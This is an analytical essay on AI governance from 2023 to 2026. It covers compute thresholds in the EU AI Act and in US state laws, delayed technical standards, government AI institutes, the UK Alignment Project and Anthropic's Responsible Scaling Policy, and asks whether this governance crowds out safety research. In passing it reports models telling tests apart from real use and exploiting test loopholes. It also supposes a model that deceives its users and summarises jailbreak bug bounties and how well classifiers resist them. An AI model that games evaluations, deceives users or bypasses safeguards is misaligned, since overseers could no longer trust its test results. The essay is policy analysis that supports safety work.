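Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing, for example with benchmark results,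 that its model is well behind the most advanced ones.

The Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. Under its rule, the company normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold (10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, 10^23 for others). The Commission thought few modifications would currently meet this test and described it as mainly forward-looking.

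Finally, officials had to settle which computation counts. Toward the systemic-risk threshold, providers count the compute that generated private synthetic training data, including samples they discarded. They exclude compute used for evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, so more testing does not bring a model closer to the threshold. In distillation, where a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, they also exclude the compute used to train the parent. A small distilled model may therefore be more capable than one would expect from its official compute figure.

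### Higher thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report. Until it did, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The department proposed a reporting rule but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

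California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. One of his objections was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which again defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but any change is up to the legislature.

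New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as some models distilled from them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. One amendment replaced the cost test with a revenue test of $500 million.

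| Law or order | Compute threshold | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Provider may rebut the presumption | Applies since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological sequence data) | None for the interim threshold | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | In effect since January 2026 |
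| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 |

The EU has also amended its law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes what counts as a "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. It also postpones the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards are missing. The Commission's guidelines on what makes a system high-risk were late too. According to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, they were due on 2 February 2026, but a senior official said the Commission needed more time to provide legal certainty.

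### Three models and their duties

For many large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments a developer trains the model on. The factor of 6 comes from the computer performing about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

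Training a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The table compares this model with two larger ones, assuming that one company sells all three in the EU.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Probably none | No |
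| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | All of these, plus notification, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No |

The 7-billion-parameter model is close to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 percent, and adding 30 percent to 8.4 × 10^22 gives about 1.1 × 10^23, which is just over. If the company released its 70-billion-parameter model under a free and open-source licence, it could avoid the documentation duties but would still need the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

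The largest of the three resembles Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's telecommunications regulator estimated about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model. Such a model is presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. A developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens to exceed 10^26 FLOP with 400 billion parameters.

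Under the one-third rule, another company would become the provider of a modified version of this model only if it used more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that threshold would take 5 trillion tokens if the company trained all the parameters, so fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use one five-thousandth of the compute. Yet a modification far below the threshold could plausibly undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

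None of these numbers measures alignment. Suppose a developer trained two models with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each, and one of them learned to deceive its users. Both would have a training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the same legal duties. The provider could not avoid those duties by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission does not accept mitigations as grounds for an exemption. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide which models need examination. The provider must assess the risks of both models, and a good assessment should reveal the difference between them, but that depends on evaluation methods that researchers have not yet made reliable.

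### Whether the definitions are worth their cost

Critics can point first to how quickly thresholds become outdated. A model counts as having systemic risk when it is among the most advanced, which the Commission states is not a fixed level of capability. But the threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, so companies well behind the leaders can cross it as chips become cheaper.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to do so in the coming months. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, had a much smaller group in mind. In a statement that appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they said they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to these duties. (One provider may have several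 models, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

If the threshold stays where it is, more companies will have to do compliance work for models that are not at the frontier, and some of them will have few safety researchers to spare. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, favoured a revision with a mechanism for rebuttal. By April 2026 governments and experts had been urging an update for months, but the Commission had not committed to one.

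A threshold can also miss dangerous models. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* objects that an efficient model trained with less compute may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above the threshold. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, likewise warn that criteria for registering models may not track risk. They cite a drug-discovery model, smaller than a large language model, that took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules meeting its users' criterion for toxicity, including known chemical warfare agents. Lowering the threshold far enough to include such a model would also cover a great deal of harmless software. The executive order tried to address this kind of problem with a lower threshold, but only for biological data.

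The other objection is that drafting uses up the time of officials and experts. There is some evidence of the scale of this work:

- The month-long consultation on the 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models was one source of input from hundreds of stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).
- The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts who advise on the classification of models, among other things, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.
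- During the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, national delegations received the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) on 12 February and a third version on 5 March, each for discussion at a separate meeting.

This shows that many people took part, but not how much time they spent. Neither set of guidelines gives the hours or number of staff involved, and the Council texts covered the whole amendment, not only the definitions. The dates are also a poor measure of effort. Four years passed between the first definition of an AI system and the final guidelines on it, but the Act has 113 articles, and negotiators did not spend all that time on one of them. The guidelines for general-purpose models appeared less than three months after the consultation opened.

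A rough calculation suggests that the direct loss of research is small. Suppose each of the 60 experts spends ten days a year on classifying models and would otherwise have spent them on technical safety research. The loss would be 600 days a year, or just under three people's full-time work. Both assumptions are invented, and the second overstates the loss, since some panel members presumably work on other subjects. Most of the other participants were lawyers, diplomats and lobbyists, who would otherwise have spent almost none of this time on technical safety research.

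It is harder to say whether drafting has kept officials from starting research. The Commission's AI Office, which applies the rules for general-purpose models, also does some research. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) announces an article that the office's staff wrote with the Commission's Joint Research Centre on how evaluations can give meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. Legal work probably led them to that question, which would make the article a small example of governance prompting research. However, one article does not show what the same staff would have done with more time.

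Defenders of definitions reply that nobody can enforce a duty without a defined scope. If the Act only required tests of "dangerous models", each company could decide that its own model was not dangerous, and a court would have to settle the matter after the model's release. Guha and colleagues warn that regulation risks becoming window dressing if regulators ignore whether compliance is feasible. Their warning also supports spending time on scope.

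Training compute has practical advantages here. A developer has to plan its computing budget anyway, so it can estimate the figure before training begins. The calculation takes a few hours at most and needs no safety researcher. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would fit the purpose better, but regulators would need tests that measure those capabilities reliably, and many existing tests do not. They would also have to wait until the model existed. (Compute is cheap only for a developer that reports it honestly, since Reuel and colleagues found no method by which outsiders could verify a training run.)

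These replies are persuasive about the drawn share. A threshold calculated by multiplying three numbers takes very little research time, and it was probably a sensible choice in 2023, when the alternative was to wait for a science of evaluation. But a rule that avoids an unsolved measurement problem creates little demand for a solution. If the EU had tied its duties to measured capabilities, more companies and governments would have had reason to pay for better measurements, although the duties would have been harder to enforce.

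The Act does allow for this, since it provides for technical tools, indicators and benchmarks to identify high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can specify in further legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a report on an internal Commission note on priorities. These included the review of the compute threshold, while the criteria for systemic risk were among the items to set aside. The summary is second-hand and gives no reasons, but it is the most direct evidence here for the critics' view of where officials' attention goes, because the Commission apparently had to choose and put the threshold ahead of the criteria that might improve on it.

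## 2023 to 2026: governments require tests and standards that research has not supplied

Since 2023 governments have asked developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, make AI-generated content recognisable and keep systems accurate and unbiased, but researchers have no reliable method for some of these tasks. Whether officials should have funded research instead of writing such rules depends largely on how governments responded when they noticed the gap.

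### Requirements without reliable methods

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document simulated attacks on them. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues compared such requirements with published research and found no settled way to carry out these evaluations comprehensively and reliably. Many risks had no test at all, and the existing tests were of doubtful validity.

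The cheapest way to test whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon is to give it exam questions about laboratory methods, but a model that answers them well may still be a poor guide for someone doing the work. A trial with real beginners would be more informative, but it takes months, and the developer may have released a newer model before it ends. A provider that uses only the exam could plausibly claim to meet the "state of the art", since that phrase sets no minimum level of reliability.

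In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues wrote that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Models did become more resistant to misuse. AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

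Chinese regulators have come closer to requiring alignment itself. Their 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users of an online service see, require providers to orient these systems towards "mainstream values" and to stop the spread of negative information. Reuel and colleagues name Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, as one method for giving models particular values. But models trained this way don't always follow their principles. A provider can instead filter out banned content after a model produces it, which may satisfy an inspector but leaves the model's goals unchanged. Such rules therefore probably create more demand for filters than for alignment research.

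In the United States, Executive Order 14110 prioritised finding techniques to authenticate content and detect AI-generated material. One such technique is watermarking, in which a developer builds a pattern into a model's output that software can recognise. Reuel and colleagues found significant advances in watermarking, but detecting AI-generated content without a watermark remained difficult for text, images and audio. A forger can choose a model that adds no watermark, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that skilled users can often remove one. Research on this problem is useful against fraud, but most of it would not count as technical safety research, because a model that produces a fake video on request is doing what its user intended.

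"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem," a 2024 article by Guha and colleagues, examines the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Disclosure requires the least new science, although a company can disclose only what it can measure. Licensing models before release requires much more, because the agency needs a test that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. If the test is unreliable, the agency will approve some dangerous models and reject some harmless ones.

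Auditors need a standard against which to check a company's work. Without one, they can confirm only that the company followed its own procedures, which may amount to little more than symbolic compliance. Reuel and colleagues, citing Guha and colleagues, note that the scope of audits and the process for certifying auditors are still uncertain. They also report that too few outside organisations are equipped to carry out audits.

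They propose more research, but some of it differs from the research that critics fear losing. For example, they want methods for telling from a chip's activity whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Such methods would help officials enforce a reporting rule, but they would not make any system behave as intended. The work they propose on more reliable evaluations fits the definition of technical safety research much better.

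### Why Europe's technical standards were late

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. It may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

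In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The work was due by the end of April 2025, and the organisations missed the deadline. The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Omnibus, then postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support:

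| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Unsolved problems explain part of the delay. The Act's recitals call for data sets with "appropriate statistical properties" and attention to possible biases, but Reuel and colleagues point out that fairness has no universally accepted definition. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate screening tool would pass 50 from the first group and 30 from the second. If the law required equal pass rates, with 40 passing from each group, the tool would have to reject ten qualified people from the first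 and pass ten unqualified people from the second. Research can't settle which tool is fair, so a standards committee has to make a value judgment or leave it to the companies.

Other standards were late even though they required no scientific advance. The draft on quality management, which covers how a company organises and records its work, was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. By then all ten topics were six months overdue. Manufacturers have used general quality management standards since the 1980s, so the main obstacle must have been procedural. Standards committees work by consensus, national bodies comment and vote on drafts, and the Commission checks each standard before giving it legal effect. The Commission had also sent its request a year before legislators adopted the Act, so the committee started from a text that was still changing.

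Industry could influence both the standards and the timetable. Standards organisations rely mostly on contributions from the industries the rules will cover. Reuel and colleagues consider this mostly harmless when everyone wants devices to work together, but riskier when the standard determines a company's legal duties. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's application. The Commission proposed a delay that November. It could instead have written its own technical specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late, or let the duties apply without standards.

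Procedure therefore best explains the missed deadline, since it affected even the topics that needed no new science. Industry pressure probably helps explain why the missing standards led to a postponement instead of a substitute, although legislators were also reasonably concerned that companies would not know how to comply.

The delay is weak evidence that standards work draws people away from alignment research, because the standards concern uses such as recruitment and credit, and most of the people who write them would not otherwise study the goals of advanced models. The separate duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. The delay may have slightly reduced the research that the rules prompt, because companies now have more than an extra year before they need accuracy and robustness tests that will satisfy an inspector.

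### Government agencies in the United States and the EU

Executive Order 14110 gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. NIST had to write guidance on red-teaming, and developers of the largest models had to report the results of red-team tests based on that guidance. NIST had 270 days to write the guidance and several other documents, which left little time for new research on how to test models.

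An executive order cannot provide new money. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, and cut NIST's total budget by roughly a tenth. The institute therefore had to build a testing programme and produce guidance on a small budget. If it neglected research, the budget and the deadlines are a simpler explanation than a preference for documents among its officials.

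NIST also formed a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise on how to measure AI safety. It began with about 200 members and grew to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its members produced useful methods or spent their time in unproductive meetings.

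In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the government's main point of contact for the AI industry. CAISI continued to test models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards so that testers could see the underlying capabilities. The testing concentrated on national security, which is closer to research on misuse than to research on whether a model shares its developer's goals.

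NIST's AI consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026 and divided its work among six groups. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, and another writes templates for documenting data sets, models and tests. Some of the same experts could probably contribute to either group, so research and documentation might compete for their time. No public account shows how many hours each group receives.

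NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency revised in September 2026, describes its "super intelligence efforts" as research, testing, guidelines and the application of best practices. By late November the US institute had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget was about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

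The American case is a rough test of whether governance work displaces safety research in government. If the executive order's demands had displaced research at NIST, revoking the order in January 2025 should have left more room for it. Yet the institute's budget in 2026 was about what Congress had allowed in 2024, and its mandate had moved further from safety. The comparison isn't clean, because the administration that revoked the order also had different priorities, but it suggests that those priorities mattered more than the amount of legal work.

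The EU's AI Office has had to do both legal and technical work. The European Commission announced in May 2024 that the office would have about 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists, but did not say how many of each. Reuel and colleagues note that the first round of hiring emphasised technical expertise. The office could in principle have hired an engineer in place of a lawyer, but it needs lawyers because it enforces a law.

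Governments have not absorbed many researchers. According to figures that Reuel and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, compared with more than 65 percent into companies and more than 25 percent into academia. Some of those government jobs would have been in research. The figures come from a 2017 publication, before governments founded AI institutes, so the government share may have grown since.

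Reuel and colleagues encourage researchers to join advisory panels and standards committees, or to work full-time in government, though they acknowledge that this can mean lower pay and slower academic promotion. They cite the groundings of the Boeing 737. Engineers at the US aviation regulator had not fully understood the software implicated in the crashes, so the regulator classified it as low-risk and did not scrutinize it more closely. A researcher who prevented a similar mistake with an AI system might do more good than she would have in a laboratory.

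### The Alignment Project

The main counterexample to the claim about governments is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On its website, AISI describes its work as "rigorous AI research to enable advanced AI governance", and Reuel and colleagues list foundational safety research as one of its three original activities. It is part of a ministry and exists largely because politicians wanted to govern AI, but it also conducts and funds technical research.

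In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its priorities seemed to change. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a focus on serious security risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and a new team on criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, said the institute's work "won't change". Despite this focus on security, the institute started a fund for alignment five months later.

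The government launched this fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million and for cloud computing credits, and private investors offered capital to companies working on alignment. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

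The fund's research goals were to prevent AI systems that attempt dangerous actions from carrying them out (researchers call this AI control) and to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both goals address the problem that critics say governance neglects.

Applicants had six weeks to submit a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor before a separate panel assessed them, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, or about one in 13 applications.

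By the time the institute announced the grants in February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The 60 projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

AISI described three of the projects in some detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden goals.
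- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are studying how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and how designers could influence that behaviour by choosing what a system remembers and forgets.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Theirs should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this helps developers steer training towards aligned models.

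None of these projects involves writing reports for a regulator. They are early-stage research, and it is too soon to know whether any of them will work.

### How much of this research would have happened anyway

A grant adds research only if the recipients would otherwise have done something else. In an earlier programme, the Challenge Fund, AISI sought proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (AI Security Institute, *Grants*). The Alignment Project's first-stage criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and the team and its resources. None required applicants to explain what they would do without the money.

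Other features of the fund suggest that it did add research. In its Alignment Forum post *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute said it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community "currently underrates". It also invited applications from researchers who had never considered alignment before. Researchers from other fields add more to alignment than people who already work on it, provided their work is useful.

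The three example projects probably differ in this respect. Without a grant, Bergemann and Morris might well have spent the time on other questions in economics. Silverstein had already helped develop the new optimiser, so some of that research would have continued, though perhaps without the tests related to alignment. LawZero was already developing Scientist AI and would presumably have continued, possibly more slowly. These are guesses from short project descriptions, and the other 57 projects may be quite different.

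Without the fund, the money might still have gone to alignment research. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their own safety research, and Schmidt Sciences makes research grants. OpenAI, for example, might have spent its £5.6 million contribution on other outside alignment grants. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research, said the contribution "complements our internal alignment work". This suggests that OpenAI did not regard it as a replacement for that work, but doesn't show what else the company would have funded.

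How much research the fund added depends on how much would have happened without it. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year in salary and other expenses, £27 million pays for 270 years of work. The fund added 135 of those years if half the work would have happened anyway, but only 27 if nine-tenths would have. The £100,000 figure is invented, and some of the £27 million may be computing credits.

Applying for grants takes time too. If each of the 800 applications took 20 hours, together they took 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, and most were unsuccessful. The 20-hour figure is also invented, but the first-stage form was short, with limits of 500 words each for the problem and the timetable. Even if every applicant would otherwise have been doing safety research, the time lost would outweigh the benefit only if less than about 3 percent of the funded research was additional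 (8 divided by 270).

AISI could replace these guesses with evidence by following up the 41 applicants who were shortlisted but received no grant. They had strong proposals in the same field, so they are a reasonable comparison group. The fund added little if most of them carried out their projects with other money, and probably added a lot if most dropped their projects.

Even research that clearly depended on the fund would not fully count as induced research, because no rule or commitment required it. The government chose to pay for it through an institute that also advises on policy. The project is therefore better evidence that officials who govern AI still have time to support research than that rules create demand for it.

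### The missing second round

The government said in February 2026 that a second funding round was due to open that summer, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* repeated this on the project's website. The round did not open as planned. By August, the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The page mentioned plans for other academic grants but did not explain the change.

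There are several possible reasons. The first round awarded all the money the coalition had announced, so a second would have needed new contributions. AISI's researchers had also promised to support 60 projects and may not have had time for more. Or the institute may have moved staff and money to testing, cyber security or advice for ministers, which would be a real case of crowding out. Nothing AISI has published favours one of these explanations over the others.

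In October 2026 the government allocated £120 million to AISI, which makes a general shortage of money look less likely. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that this sum covers testing AI systems, research and technical standards, but does not give the amount for each. If a third went to research, that £40 million would exceed the whole first round of the Alignment Project, though the research might concern misuse instead of alignment.

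Ministers have also given the institute more work. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on human control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports a letter to Burnham from about the same time, in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

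A standard for independent checks would have to rely on those same techniques. The researchers who know where the techniques fail are probably best placed to write it, and AISI has a limited number of them. AISI can write the standards without losing research if it uses the new money to hire more people. If it cannot hire them quickly enough, its senior researchers will have to divide their time between writing the standards and working on the problems that make the standards hard to write.

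## 2023 to 2026: company safety frameworks and the staff time they absorb

AI companies also depend on a small number of people who know where safety techniques fail. Several of these companies adopted written safety rules before any law required it. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long account of what had gone wrong with the old one. His account is the most direct insider testimony that governance can take safety staff away from more important work.

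### How the first policy worked

The RSP was built on if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of capability, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered more capable ones, such as a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

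Staff had to test models every three months and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. The tests had to leave enough margin that a model below a threshold would still be below it after roughly sixfold further scaling.

If a model in training had crossed the threshold for biological weapons in March and the ASL-3 safeguards had not been ready until June, Anthropic would have had to pause for three months. The threat of such a delay was meant to give the whole company, not only its safety team, a reason to finish the safeguards on time.

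As late as 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But the policy had an escape clause. Williams and Freund note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

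The testing schedule soon conflicted with the quality of the research it governed. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the requirements it failed to meet in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations late, though only by three days, because its teams were still improving their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. Some tests lacked basic techniques of this kind, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, which Anthropic said its methods could not confidently predict anyway. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

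### Karnofsky's claim about safety staff

Karnofsky is a former head of a large philanthropic funder. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He hoped they would push companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, focusing mainly on its RSP, and began pushing for the rewrite a month later.

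In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". He expects three kinds of harm from a policy that demands a lot of work for a modest benefit. People may follow the letter of a requirement they think unreasonable and neglect its spirit. Others may turn against safety work in general. Safety-minded staff, who often do much of the work such policies create, may be diverted from what should be their top priorities.

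The last of these is the narrow form of the crowding-out claim, and Karnofsky is in a good position to know. But he presents it as a risk of badly designed policies and gives no number of people or hours. He also doesn't say what the top priorities were. They could have been alignment research, but his examples suggest that some were ordinary computer security. Elsewhere he writes more definitely that the old policy distorted Anthropic's work on safeguards and risk assessment "on a daily basis".

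Time spent on compliance does not have to come from researchers, as his own job shows. He spent more than a year working mainly on the RSP, but his background is in grantmaking, so he probably would not have spent that year on experiments otherwise.

### Classifiers that block jailbreaks

Karnofsky counts protection against jailbreaks as a partial success. Anthropic's main tool is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, use a language model to generate many examples of each, and train the classifiers on those examples. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised this project largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

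Anthropic has published several tests of these "constitutional classifiers":

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty on a prototype, 2024 | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test of an improved version | 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts | 4.4 percent succeeded, against 86 percent without classifiers |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
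| Second generation, January 2026 | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The improved version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model with it took 23.7 percent more compute. The second generation cut the extra compute to about 1 percent by screening every conversation with a lightweight check and passing only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

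In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This advance in testing should help Anthropic repair weaknesses before attackers find them, but the system's success also means that some jailbreaks still worked.

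A LessWrong commenter who replied to Karnofsky thinks the achievement is overstated. He believes anyone can jailbreak essentially any model in about ten hours, a trivial delay for someone who plans to spend months on a biological weapon, though he says he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Participants in the 2025 public challenge spent an average of about 11 hours, and only about 1 percent of them passed every level. Ten hours was therefore too little for most participants, but it may be enough for a very skilled attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed only several hours to find a universal jailbreak in a recent model. The classifiers probably stop many amateurs and delay experts.

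Research was only part of the work. As Karnofsky describes it, staff had to:

- build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply
- deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked
- decide which customers deserved an exemption
- make sure that partners who sold access to the models ran the same classifiers

Many of the people whose help he needed were busy with other things. He thinks the policy helped mainly by making resistance to jailbreaks a declared company goal, which gave those people a reason to cooperate. Engineers, sales staff and managers do most of these tasks, so the tasks add a lot to compliance hours but little to the drawn share.

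Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that it is "not obvious" that building the classifiers was better than what the researchers would otherwise have done, although he favours projects with useful results and this one was fairly quick. He is also unsure whether the goal deserved all the energy it received.

The work on classifiers is thus induced research that may have displaced other safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 researchers each spent half a year on it, and that eight of them would otherwise have worked on alignment and four on making models more capable. The policy then induced six researcher-years of technical safety research and displaced four, a net gain of two. But all six went to preventing misuse, and the four displaced years came from alignment research.

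### Protecting model weights

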